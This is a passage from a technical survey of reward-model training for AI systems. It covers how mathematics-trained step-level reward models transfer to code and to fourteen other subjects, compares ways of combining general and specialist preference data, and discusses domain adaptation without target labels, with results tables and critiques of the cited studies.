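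### From mathematics to code

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two step-level reward models from Qwen2.5-72B, one on mathematics solutions and one on code. They used each to pick one of eight programs written by a policy, or one of four when the policy was QwQ-32B. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first with the mathematics-trained model and then with the code-trained one.

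| Policy | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 86.0 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 78.6 | 22.6 / 18.7 | 54.2 / 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 91.5 / 89.0 | 78.8 / 78.4 | 30.3 / 29.7 | 60.1 / 60.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 89.6 / 86.0 | 76.2 / 79.6 | 41.9 / 41.9 | 54.2 / 53.1 |

The mathematics-trained model did better in eight of the twelve comparisons and worse in two. It solved an average of 63.6% of the problems across the twelve, compared with 62.6% for the code-trained model and 60.8% for majority voting. Many of the differences are small. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so a difference of 2.5 points there is four problems.

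Mathematics training evidently did not make the model worse at choosing code. But the code-trained model may be a weak comparison, because a language model labelled all its training steps, while the mathematics data included a large set labelled by people. The team also filtered mathematics data to keep only steps on which several language models agreed. Better labels could have made up for training on a different subject. The study also lacks a baseline in which Qwen2.5-72B judges the programs without step-level training, so some of the skill may come from what the model had already learned about code.

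Chen and colleagues suggest that the mathematics-trained model recognises patterns of reasoning that the two fields share, such as rechecking earlier work. They measured how similarly pairs of answers activate a language model's weights. Mathematics and code answers selected by a reward model were more alike (30.95) than unselected ones (26.75). However, selected answers are also correct more often, and correct answers may resemble one another for other reasons.

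An earlier experiment gave less consistent results. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), a reward model learned from step labels in mathematics but only from final labels in code and other tasks. The comparison model used final labels throughout. The step labels consistently improved the choice of mathematics solutions. On LiveCodeBench, they helped a 9-billion-parameter reward model and hurt a 32-billion-parameter one. On GPQA's science questions, they hurt the smaller model and helped the larger one.

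### Fourteen subjects

Law is a harder test than code for a reward model trained on mathematics. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used about 150 questions from each of 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and reward models that scored each step weighted a vote among 16 of them.

The table gives the accuracy of a plain majority vote, then the gain in percentage points from using each model to weight the votes. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and LlamaPRM800K were trained only on mathematics steps. VersaPRM is LlamaPRM800K with further training on all 14 subjects.

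| Subject | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Engineering | 51.7 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| Computer science | 55.8 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.8 |
| Business | 61.3 | +1.7 | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Economics | 62.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
| Biology | 75.4 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
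| Health | 63.4 | +0.1 | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| Psychology | 61.6 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Law | 35.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Other | 55.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +3.5 |

The mathematics-trained models rarely made the vote worse, but they hardly improved it outside mathematics and the physical sciences. One question counts for about 0.7 points, so most of their gains in the humanities amount to a single question or less. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 1.3 points in law for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, but the detailed results list that gain for Math-Shepherd, another mathematics-trained model.

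VersaPRM's extra training used up to 500 separate questions per subject. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the 70-billion-parameter version, which was given the correct answer, marked the first bad step. The team checked 90 solutions by hand and estimates that about 75% of the full set is labelled correctly.

VersaPRM might have improved only because it learned the format of MMLU-Pro questions. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training one model on the mathematics part of their data and another on an equally large random sample of all subjects. The model trained on the mixed sample did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so a variety of subjects helped when the format and amount of data stayed the same.

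*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence for mixing subjects. Reward models that output a score directly chose much worse answers when trained only on the test subject than when trained on all 14 subjects. The 14-subject training set was also much larger, so this compares a little matching data with a lot of mixed data. Models that write out a check before giving a verdict depended much less on data from other subjects.

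Lee and colleagues also found that step-level scoring loses its advantage outside mathematics, even with training on every subject. One reason is that the labels are noisy. Another is that longer solutions give the model more chances to reject a good step. If it wrongly rejects 3% of good steps, independently of one another, a flawless five-step solution passes 86% of the time and a flawless twenty-step one only 54%. Step-level models also do badly on solutions in which a mistake is later corrected. Some of the weakness in law may therefore come from the scoring method, and a mathematics-trained model that scores whole solutions might transfer better.

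### Why code and law might differ

A step in a proof or a program usually follows from what is already on the page, so a competent reader can check it by working through it. A legal answer may depend on a rule that isn't in the question. In American law, for instance, a merchant's signed promise to keep an offer open can be binding even if nobody paid for it. A reward model that hasn't learned this rule can't detect the error in a step that contradicts it, even if the model is good at following arguments.

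The gains in physics and chemistry fit the idea that mathematics training transfers to similar reasoning. The results support this idea only partly, because the same models gained less in computer science than in business, where many questions probably require arithmetic. Answering a multiple-choice question about computing is a different task from choosing a working program.

Missing knowledge can't fully explain why LlamaPRM800K gained only 1.0 point in law. VersaPRM has the same underlying language model, and it gained 7.9 points after extra training that included at most 500 legal questions. That is too few to teach much law, unless the test questions depend on the same few rules. The extra training more likely taught the model to apply legal knowledge it already had. Missing knowledge better explains the results in history, where VersaPRM gained only 1.5 points even after training on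 the subject.

*ContextPRM* (2025) argues that the form of reasoning matters most. It relabels VersaPRM's training solutions and trains a model to judge whether each step follows from the one before. Training LlamaPRM800K further on psychology alone produced an average gain over majority voting of 3.6 points across subjects. Training on philosophy alone gave 3.4 points, physics 1.7 and history 1.2. The paper attributes the difference to some subjects being "logic-intensive" and others "knowledge-intensive", but physics also relies on logic. A simpler explanation, which the paper also offers, is that a model already trained on mathematics has less to learn from similar material.

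One of the paper's own examples also shows how hard it is to separate form from knowledge. A solution wrongly states that breaking down fatty acids requires biotin. VersaPRM scores the step 0.98, and the *ContextPRM* model scores it 0.01. The step is coherent, so recognizing the mistake requires knowledge of biochemistry.

The underlying language model's strengths also matter. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and LlamaPRM800K were trained on the same mathematics steps, but the first was built on a mathematics model and the second on a general one. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gained more in mathematics but less in biology, health and law. When Zeng and colleagues trained a similar mathematics model on the 14 subjects, it still did worse than VersaPRM.

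The code result and the law result are harder to compare because they come from different kinds of models. Chen and colleagues used a general language model with 72 billion parameters, while Zeng and colleagues tested mathematics-trained models with 7 or 8 billion. Testing the larger model on law and the smaller ones on code would show how much of the difference in results comes from the subject.

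## Joint training, training in stages, and merging models

A developer with both general and specialist preference pairs can train on them together, train on one set after the other, or train separate models and combine them. The two sets often differ in size by a factor of a hundred, and the larger one may reflect a different standard, so the choice of method can matter as much as the data.

### Why the mixing ratio matters

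An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a medical reward model has to learn only how many points a stated caveat should add to an answer's score. The developer has 1,000 pairs from clinicians and 100,000 general pairs. The clinicians' pairs give an estimate that is right on average but noisy, with a variance V_T of 0.04, so it is typically off by 0.2. The general pairs give a much less noisy estimate, with a variance V_S of 0.0004, but casual users value caveats differently, so this estimate has a bias b of 0.2.

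If the general estimate gets a share α of the weight and the clinicians' estimate gets the rest, the expected squared error is

α²(V_S + b²) + (1 − α)²V_T,

which is smallest when

α = V_T / (V_T + V_S + b²).

The best share for the general data here is 0.04/0.0804, or about 50%. Simple pooling gives it 99% because every pair counts equally. The table shows the squared error under each approach and what changes with ten times as many clinician pairs.

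| Clinician pairs | Clinician pairs alone | Simple pooling | Best share | Error at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 50% | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.033 | 9% | 0.004 |

With 1,000 clinician pairs, including the right share of general data halves the error, while pooling the two datasets doesn't reduce it. With 10,000 pairs, the general data can add little, and pooling makes the error about eight times as large as using the clinician pairs alone.

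Collecting more general pairs doesn't solve this problem. With 1,000 clinician pairs, pooling in 1,000 general pairs lowers the error from 0.040 to 0.030, but every pair after that raises it. Even at the best share, going from 10,000 general pairs to 100,000 only lowers the error from 0.021 to 0.020, because extra pairs reduce the variance but not the bias.

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, derive the same formula for estimating an average. They point out that the best share always beats target data alone in this setting, even if the other data is unrelated, though the gain may be tiny. But the best share depends on the bias, which nobody knows in advance, so they recommend trying several shares and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out target data. In their tests on film reviews, this method came close to the best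 possible result, while unweighted pooling could get worse as they added reviews from another site.

### A weight for each pair

A real reward model learns many preferences at once, and the bias from out-of-domain data differs among them. For example, casual users and clinicians may agree almost completely about factual errors but disagree about length. A single mixing ratio down-weights the out-of-domain data equally for both.

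*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every training pair its own weight, starting at 1. After a stretch of training, the method calculates how the loss on a small target set would have changed if each pair had counted slightly more or less. It adjusts the weights accordingly and resumes training. Pairs that help in the target domain gain weight, whatever their subject.

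The team trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 155,577 votes by Arena users and tested it on science, mathematics and code pairs whose labels came from qualified annotators or checked answers. Without weighting the votes, the test loss was 0.663, barely better than chance (0.693). With weighting, it fell to 0.557, which means the typical probability the model gave to the preferred answer rose from about 52% to 57%. Reweighting alone produced a clear gain, but the model was still weak at predicting preferences, and the method used 6,796 target pairs to set the weights.

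Those target pairs could have gone into training instead, so the team compared the two uses. With 33,000 general votes and various numbers of target pairs, it was always best to keep 250 target pairs for setting the weights and train on the rest. The first few hundred expert comparisons may therefore be more useful for deciding how to use the general data than as training examples.

Another of the team's experiments resembles the pooling problem in the illustration. Adding 110,000 pairs labelled by the AI model Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 pairs labelled by people gave no improvement over the human labels alone. With learned weights, the mixture did better than either source alone. Weights learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a developer needs to run the compute-heavy search only on the small model.

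### General training first, specialised training second

Training in stages, with the specialist pairs last, avoids the need to choose a mixing ratio. The forum experiments trained on votes first and curated comparisons afterwards. Cheng and colleagues also trained in stages in 2023, using their simulated researcher, manager, talk-show host and poet. They trained LLaMA-7B on about 91,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, then trained a separate copy on each profession's pairs. The results are mainly of historical interest because the language model is old and ChatGPT played all four professionals.

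The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent on held-out pairs from each profession. WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM are two other general preference datasets.

| General stage | Researcher | Manager | Host | Poet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 72.3 | 85.3 | 80.1 | 77.9 |
| Anthropic's pairs | 80.9 | 78.2 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 83.1 |
| Anthropic's, WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM | 81.4 | 76.0 | 87.6 | 83.6 | 82.2 |

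The general stage added 5.2 points, although Anthropic's crowdworkers had no reason to favour the style of a poet or a manager. The model probably learned the basic skill of giving answers comparable scores in that stage, which left less to learn in the second. Adding two more general datasets made the specialised models slightly worse on average, so more general data doesn't always help.

As the second stage went on, forgetting reduced accuracy on Anthropic's own test pairs for all four professions. This could be dangerous in a real application, because a reward model tuned to a profession's style might stop detecting harmful answers.

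Two measures reduced the loss of general accuracy. One was using the larger general set in the first stage. The other was training the model in the second stage to predict the text of each preferred answer as well as to rank the pair. With this extra objective at a tenth of full strength, the model kept much more of its general accuracy, and its average accuracy across the professions hardly changed (82.9% against 83.1%). At full strength, the extra objective noticeably reduced accuracy on the professions. When training started from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA already fine-tuned on example answers, the model lost general accuracy faster and reached only 80.4% on the professions.

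Cheng and colleagues didn't test the more obvious remedy of keeping some general pairs in the second stage. In the counselling experiment, a model trained on an even mixture scored nearly as well on each test as a model trained on the matching source, which suggests that this remedy would work when the two standards are compatible.

A newer remedy changes the updates instead of the data. *HPSv3++* (2026) extends a reward model for generated images to images from more recent generators. It removes the part of each update on the new comparisons that conflicts with a reference direction representing the earlier training. This protects old skills only to the extent that the reference direction captures them.

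### Averaging the weights of two models

Both approaches so far need preference pairs from the target domain. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, tried to do almost entirely without them. Many specialised language models are freely available, trained on worked solutions or programs instead of comparisons. If such a model and a general reward model started from the same base model, their internal weights correspond one to one, and a developer can average them:

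merged weight = λ × specialist's weight + (1 − λ) × reward model's weight.

The scoring layer comes from the reward model alone, because the specialist doesn't have one. The team trained a reward model from Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback and merged it with three specialists, using λ = 0.35. The table gives pairwise accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety |
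|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 68.2 | 78.9 | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 |
| Merged with MetaMath (mathematics) | 79.6 | 85.7 | 95.8 | 44.5 | 43.5 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH (mathematics) | 85.2 | 84.1 | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 |
| Merged with a code model | 71.8 | 84.3 | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 |

The gains in mathematics are large for a method that involves no further training. The gains are less domain-specific than one might expect, since a mathematics specialist improved code judgements slightly more than the code specialist did. On a second, much smaller test, the code specialist did better on code. Merging both MAmmoTH and the code model at once, with a weight of 0.2 each, kept the full gain in mathematics and most of the gain in code.

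Merging lowered scores on difficult chat by 2 to 3 points and on safety by about 1. The original reward model was already below chance on both, so these figures don't show how much merging would harm a model that performed well on them. With a reward model built on Mistral, another language model, difficult chat scores improved and safety scores again fell.

The Mistral version also gives reason for some caution about the mathematics scores. Merging raised its RewardBench accuracy in mathematics from 55% to 85%, but when it chose the best of 16 answers to school mathematics problems, the share of correct choices rose only from 44.2% to 46.6%. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the preferred answer is a reference solution and the rejected one is a wrong solution by GPT-4, so a specialist trained on many reference solutions may score them partly by their style. The Llama version's best-of-16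 score rose more, from 35.3% to about 40.6%. For code, the score did not change. The team attributes this to a low ceiling on the achievable score, but they also sampled the programs at a setting that makes the candidates very similar, so there was little to choose between.

Choosing λ still takes a few labelled pairs from the target domain, so Lin and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on those pairs would work as well as merging. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the pairs themselves but barely changed it elsewhere. This was hardly a fair test of fine-tuning, though. Judging by the reported percentages, the sets contained about 32 mathematics pairs and 84 code pairs. The team made one pass through them in batches of eight, which means four small updates for mathematics. The result shows that a few dozen pairs can be enough to pick a merging weight, but it gives little indication of how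 well fine-tuning on several hundred would work.

The merged model gains the specialist model's knowledge of its field, but its standard of judgement still comes from the general preference pairs. Merging should therefore help with an input shift, such as unfamiliar mathematics, but help much less if clinicians rank answers differently from casual users. The team tested only mathematics and code, where understanding the answers better is usually enough to tell which one to prefer.

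*Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) merges a text reward model with a vision-language model to avoid collecting preference data about images. *Command A* (2025), the report on a language model for businesses, describes merging specialised policies using weights found by manual search. Giving a specialist more weight usually improved performance in its own field, but the losses in other fields were much harder to predict. Developers therefore have to test a merged model in every field that matters, including those the merge wasn't meant to affect.

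### Interference in joint training

Joint training can also hurt one domain while improving another, even if no pair has a wrong label. The reason lies in how the updates add up. For each domain, the gradient g is the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and training moves the model the opposite way. If domains e and d have shares λ_e and λ_d of the total loss, one small step of size η changes the loss on e by approximately

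−η[λ_e‖g_e‖² + λ_d(g_e · g_d)].

The first term is the improvement on e from its own data. The second is the effect of d's data on e, which is harmful when the two gradients point in partly opposite directions.

Suppose the safety gradient has length 1, the mathematics gradient has length 3, and their dot product is −1.5. With equal shares, the bracket for safety is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the safety loss rises with each step. If safety gets three quarters of the weight, the bracket becomes 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375, and the losses on both domains fall. The best ratio therefore depends on the size of each domain's gradient as well as the amount of data.

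In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) use this formula to explain a "seesaw effect" in judges that assess two answers in writing before choosing one. Like PairRM in the medical comparison, such a judge isn't strictly a reward model, but it does the same job and learns from the same pairs. The team used about 25,000 pairs each for mathematics, code and safety. In mixed training, the judge writes several assessments of each pair, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the ones that end in the right choice.

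The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four tests per domain, for judges built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| A separate specialist for each domain | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Mixed method, mathematics only | 83.9 | 68.6 | 56.3 |
| Mixed method, mathematics and code | 84.7 | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| Mixed method, all three | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |

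Preference data for mathematics and code transferred in both directions. Training on mathematics alone improved accuracy on code by more than 5 points, and adding code pairs slightly improved accuracy in mathematics. Training without safety pairs made the judge worse at safety than it was before training, a case of negative transfer, but adding them lowered its accuracy in mathematics by 3 points. The judge trained on all three domains was still far better than the untrained judge in every domain, so interference here means that it scored below the specialist judges.

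The table also suggests that interference explains only part of that shortfall. Training on a "mixture" of mathematics alone is single-domain training, so the result should match the mathematics specialist, but it scored 3 points lower. Something other than mixing, perhaps the length or settings of the run, must account for that difference. Only about 2 of the 5.1 points between the specialist and the three-domain judge in mathematics appeared when the other domains were added.

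Studies of joint training for policies, which can learn from several kinds of reward at once, have mixed results. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) mixed mathematics and chat in ratios from 1:9 to 9:1, and at every ratio the policy did worse than the best specialist in each field. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that joint training kept weakening a policy's ability to follow strict instructions, so the team trained three specialists and merged them. By contrast, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used a single reward model to score both mathematics and chat answers, and found that adding chat prompts to mathematics training kept the mathematics gains and most of the gains in open-ended tasks. Conflicts may therefore come partly from combining different kinds of reward, but the studies differ in too many other ways to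 settle this.

For judges that write out their reasoning, part of the conflict seems to come from how they reason. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, trained judges in two styles of reasoning. One goes through many criteria, such as tone and clarity, and the other first solves the problem and then checks the answers against the solution. Compared with a judge trained on unstructured reasoning, the many-criteria judge gained 1.1 points on questions of taste and lost 2.0 on questions of correctness, while the solve-first judge lost 2.3 on taste and gained 0.6 on correctness. A judge trained to use the first style for taste and the second for correctness gained 1.8 points on taste and 1.3 on correctness. Joint training worked well here because the model learned a different procedure for each kind of question.

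### Specialists as teachers for one judge

Su and colleagues propose to keep the domains apart at first and combine them later. They train one specialist judge per domain, then train a new judge, the student, with the three specialists as teachers. The student writes its own assessment of a pair. The specialist for that domain then reads the assessment and gives the probability with which it would have written each token. The training signal for a token is

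ln(specialist's probability) − ln(student's probability).

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.3, the signal is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the signal is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. Because each token gets its own signal, the student can learn which part of its reasoning was wrong, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on the final choice only marks the whole assessment right or wrong.

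The mixing ratio also matters in this method. The three domains supplied equal numbers of prompts, but assessments of mathematics are long, so mathematics made up 63% of the tokens and safety only 15%. The team therefore reweighted the tokens so that each domain counted for a third. Without this correction, accuracy was 3.4 points lower in code, 2.5 points lower in safety, and unchanged in mathematics. A developer who balances a dataset by counting pairs may still be training mostly on one domain.

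The next table gives average accuracy in per cent over all 16 of the team's tests, for two base models.

| Base model | Untrained | Specialists | Mixed training | Specialists as teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.3 | 77.4 | 71.5 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.1 | 75.1 | 72.7 | 76.1 |

The student beat mixed training in 31 of 32 comparisons, and with the DeepSeek model it outscored its teachers on average. The exception was RM-Bench's code pairs with the Qwen model, where mixed training led by 0.3 points. The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction, because with Qwen more than a third of the average gain comes from two JudgeBench subsets that total only 163 questions.

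While scoring the student's assessments, the teachers also saw written instructions for their domain, such as solving a mathematics problem independently before comparing answers. The mixed judge was trained without this help. On the 12 tests that the team used for its detailed analysis, the student scored 3.3 points higher than the mixed judge, and removing the instructions lowered its score by 1.7 points. About half of the student's advantage on those tests may therefore come from better instructions, which a developer could also build into mixed training.

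Outside the three training domains, mixed training had a clearer win on pairs of creative writing from the benchmark RMB, scoring 67.7% to the student's 65.0%. But the student was better at picking the best of several pieces of writing in the same benchmark (52.3% to 47.0%). It also did better on ordinary chat pairs (61.0% to 58.1%), where mixed training fell below the untrained model. Neither model was trained to judge taste, so there is little reason to expect a consistent winner. These results show that a recipe that does better in its training domains may not do better elsewhere.

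### Data needs and failure modes

The recipes ask for very different amounts of specialist data, and they go wrong in different ways.

| Recipe | Target-domain pairs | Other requirements | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Enough to hold their own, or extra weight for each | The general pairs themselves | The larger source sets the standard, or domains interfere |
| Learned weights | About 250 to set the weights, more for training | Repeated training runs on a small model | Weights that fit the quirks of a small target set |
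| General, then specialised | Tens of thousands in the 2023 test | A finished general reward model | Forgetting |
| Merging | A few dozen, to choose λ | A specialist built on the same base model | Knowledge improves but the standard does not |
| Specialists as teachers | About 25,000 per domain in the 2026 test | Specialists that share the student's tokens and reveal their probabilities | The student copies its teachers' confident mistakes |

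A hospital with a few hundred clinician comparisons could not use the last recipe, because each specialist judge needs enough data to outperform a general one. Merging with a medical language model would be easy to try, but no experiment described here has tested it in medicine. If clinicians and casual users disagree, learned weights suit this amount of data better, because the hospital can use its comparisons to learn which general pairs to trust.

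Staged training is useful when the general preference data is private or no longer available, because the second stage needs only the model already trained on that data. A developer who still has the data can also include it in the second stage, which is a simple way to protect against forgetting.

None of these methods can make one model satisfy two groups that want different answers to the same prompt. Su and colleagues' student model is given no domain label, but it can usually distinguish a mathematics problem from a request for dangerous advice from the prompt alone. In Cheng and colleagues' hypothetical example, a question about the most valuable films, the prompt doesn't indicate whether the answer is for a film seminar or a business event.

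## Adapting to a domain that has no preference labels

Merging needed the fewest target comparisons, but it still took a few dozen to choose λ, and some developers have none. A hospital might have thousands of patient questions and replies on file but no record of which replies clinicians would prefer. Researchers have tried to adapt reward models to such domains by making the model's internal representations of the two domains more similar, by preserving what the language model had already learned, and by having a stronger model supply the labels.

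### Making two domains look alike

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train on labelled pairs from the source domain together with unlabelled answers from the target domain. Their method, DIAL, attaches the usual scoring layer and a second small network, the critic, to the language model Gemma-2B. The critic gives each prompt and answer a number d(x, y) that should differ between the two domains.

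DIAL's loss has two parts. The source loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the labelled source pairs. The domain loss needs no labels:

average of d over source answers − average of d over target answers.

Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the critic to make the difference between the averages as large as possible. The critic could do this just by scaling up all its outputs, so a penalty limits how steeply they can change. With that limit, the largest difference approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance the source points would have to move to land on the target points. The second step keeps the critic fixed and updates the language model to shrink the difference, while the source loss keeps pushing preferred and rejected source answers apart.

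Suppose the source is English and the target is Korean. At first, the model's internal representations form an English cluster and a Korean cluster, each with good and bad answers mixed together. The source loss separates the English cluster into preferred and rejected answers. The domain loss then makes the Korean cluster match the shape of the English one, so it also separates into two groups. If the good Korean answers end up near the good English ones, the scoring layer ranks them correctly without training on any Korean labels.

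Wu and Choudhury's plots for Korean legal questions show good answers separated from bad ones, whereas training on the English labels alone left them mixed. However, neither loss requires good answers in one domain to be placed near good answers in the other, so that match has to come from similarities the language model has already learned.

The table compares DIAL with the same model trained only on source labels and with the same model trained on target labels. The first three rows give pairwise accuracy as a fraction. The last row gives Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the model's ranking of essays matches the human graders' (1 is perfect).

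| Source → target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English forum answers → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| Formal rewrites of forum posts → the original posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled safety pairs → the full safety dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.999 |
| Fragments of student arguments → full essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

In the language test, DIAL did as well as a model trained on target labels. But the Korean, Thai and Chinese answers were machine translations of English Reddit posts and kept the original votes, so the preferences were the same by design and the test doesn't show what Korean readers prefer. Transfer between languages was also known to work fairly well without adaptation. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues consistently succeeded in applying a reward model trained in one language directly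 to others.

For the second test, a language model rewrote Reddit posts in formal English, and DIAL was evaluated on the originals, which contained slang and spelling mistakes. DIAL closed a little over half of the gap to a model trained on labels for the originals. The safety test involves no change of domain, since the ten labelled pairs and the 130,000 unlabelled examples come from the same dataset. It shows that unlabelled text can make up for scarce labels, although results ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 depending on which ten pairs the team drew.

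The essay result is the weakest. A simpler method that used no essays, only extra training to predict the text of the preferred fragments, reached 0.562, slightly above DIAL. Both are far below the 0.855 achieved with essay labels. Graders of a full essay presumably also judge how the argument develops from one paragraph to the next, which a model can't learn from labels on fragments of 10 to 100 words.

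Exposure to target text doesn't explain DIAL's gains in the language test. Training the model to predict the target text, alongside the source preference loss, gave an average accuracy of about 0.62, no better than training on source labels alone. *GRAM* (2025) did find that pre-training a reward model on unlabelled answers helped more when some of the answers came from the target task, but that model then learned from 5,000 labelled target examples.

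A policy in training constantly produces new answers, which can serve as unlabelled target data. Wu and Choudhury readapted a reward model to the policy's latest answers after every pass through a small set of prompts, some harmful and some that only sound harmful. Compared with a policy trained with a fixed reward model, theirs was faster to learn when to comply and when to refuse, and it did better on held-out prompts.

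Jia (2024) had earlier used target prompts and answers differently in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*. Jia trained a reward model on several Reddit forums so that a policy tuned with its scores would rank each forum's comparisons correctly. For a new forum, the reward model then weighted example answers during the policy's fine-tuning. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's answers to the forum's own preferred answers 67% of the time on average, against 55% after ordinary fine-tuning. These percentages measure the policy's performance and don't show how accurate the reward model was on the new forums.

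### Why alignment fails when the standard differs

Matching the feature distributions of two domains can align good answers in one with bad answers in the other. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show this with points on a line in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source points lie between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 are good. Target points lie between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 are good. Before matching, the rule "good between −1/2 and 3/2" classifies every point correctly.

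Adding 1 to every source point and subtracting 1 from every target point makes both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no critic can tell them apart. But the good source points are now above 1/2, and the good target points are below it. At every point, any rule is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a rule with no errors on the source gets every target point wrong.

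A general bound on the target error, which Zhao and colleagues take from earlier work, explains what happened. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance between domains + λ*,

where λ* is the lowest combined error that any single rule can achieve on the two domains. In the example, alignment reduced the distance to 0 but raised λ* from 0 to 1. DIAL reduces the first two terms, but a developer can't measure λ* without target labels. Wu and Choudhury's own guarantee for DIAL has no such term, because it assumes one true reward function for both domains.

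When two domains have different standards, no single rule is correct for both, whereas in the example on the line one existed until alignment destroyed it. In the warfarin question, most casual users prefer the short, friendly answer and most clinicians prefer the detailed one. If both groups see the same prompts and answers, the two clouds are identical and the domain loss is already zero. DIAL then amounts to ordinary training on the casual users' labels, so it ranks the friendly answer first. Unlabelled text can show that clinicians ask different questions, but not that they prefer different answers.

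Alignment can also fail when two domains share the same standard but have different proportions of good and bad answers. Suppose half the source answers are good but only a fifth of the target answers are. After perfect alignment, any rule must classify the same share of answers as good in both domains, so its error rates in the two domains add up to at least 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. It applies less directly to reward models, which only have to rank answers to the same prompt, but it is still a reason for caution. In DIAL's first three tests, the unlabelled answers apparently came from preference datasets with the labels removed, so good and bad answers would have been about equally common, whereas a hospital's archive might contain mostly good replies.

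Wu and Choudhury describe a similar failure in a toy task, picking the odd one out from a list of five foods. A model trained on lists of four fruits and one other food tends to learn "not a fruit", which fails on lists of vegetables or sauces. DIAL raised average accuracy on new categories from 32% to 56%, where guessing gives 20%. But if the source lists contain one vegetable among fruits and the target lists contain one fruit among vegetables, the model can align the two domains and still learn "not a fruit". They recommend more varied target data, which would make such shortcuts harder to learn.

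### Keeping representations close to the original

DIAL changes how the language model represents text. Representation anchoring, which Le and colleagues introduced alongside their comparison of six datasets, limits such changes and uses no text from the target domain. The idea is that a language model already has features useful for judging many kinds of answers, and training on one preference dataset may replace them with features that work only on that dataset.

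During training, a frozen copy of the original language model reads the same answers. For each token t of an answer, the method compares the final-layer representation h_t, a list of n numbers, with the frozen copy's version h⁰_t:

penalty = average over tokens of ‖h_t − h⁰_t‖² / n.

The total loss for a pair is the preference loss plus λ times the penalties for its two answers, with λ set to 0.0001. The frozen copy is not needed after training. In one run, the penalty added about 14% to training time.

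Le and colleagues checked whether simpler ways of limiting training would work as well. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. A 1-billion-parameter model supplied the labels, except in the last row.

| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Early stopping | 76.5 | 56.8 | 70.2 |
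| Fewer adjustable parameters | 75.5 | 55.8 | 70.0 |
| Finished update scaled back by a quarter | 75.4 | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 76.7 | 57.1 | 72.9 |
| Anchoring | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Original labels, no protection | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

Every control improved transfer, so some of the harm comes from changing the model too much. None of them matched anchoring on Anthropic Helpful. The penalty on weight changes came closest overall and did better on UltraFeedback. A weaker version of that penalty reached 59.1% on Anthropic Helpful, which cut anchoring's lead there from 4 points to 2.

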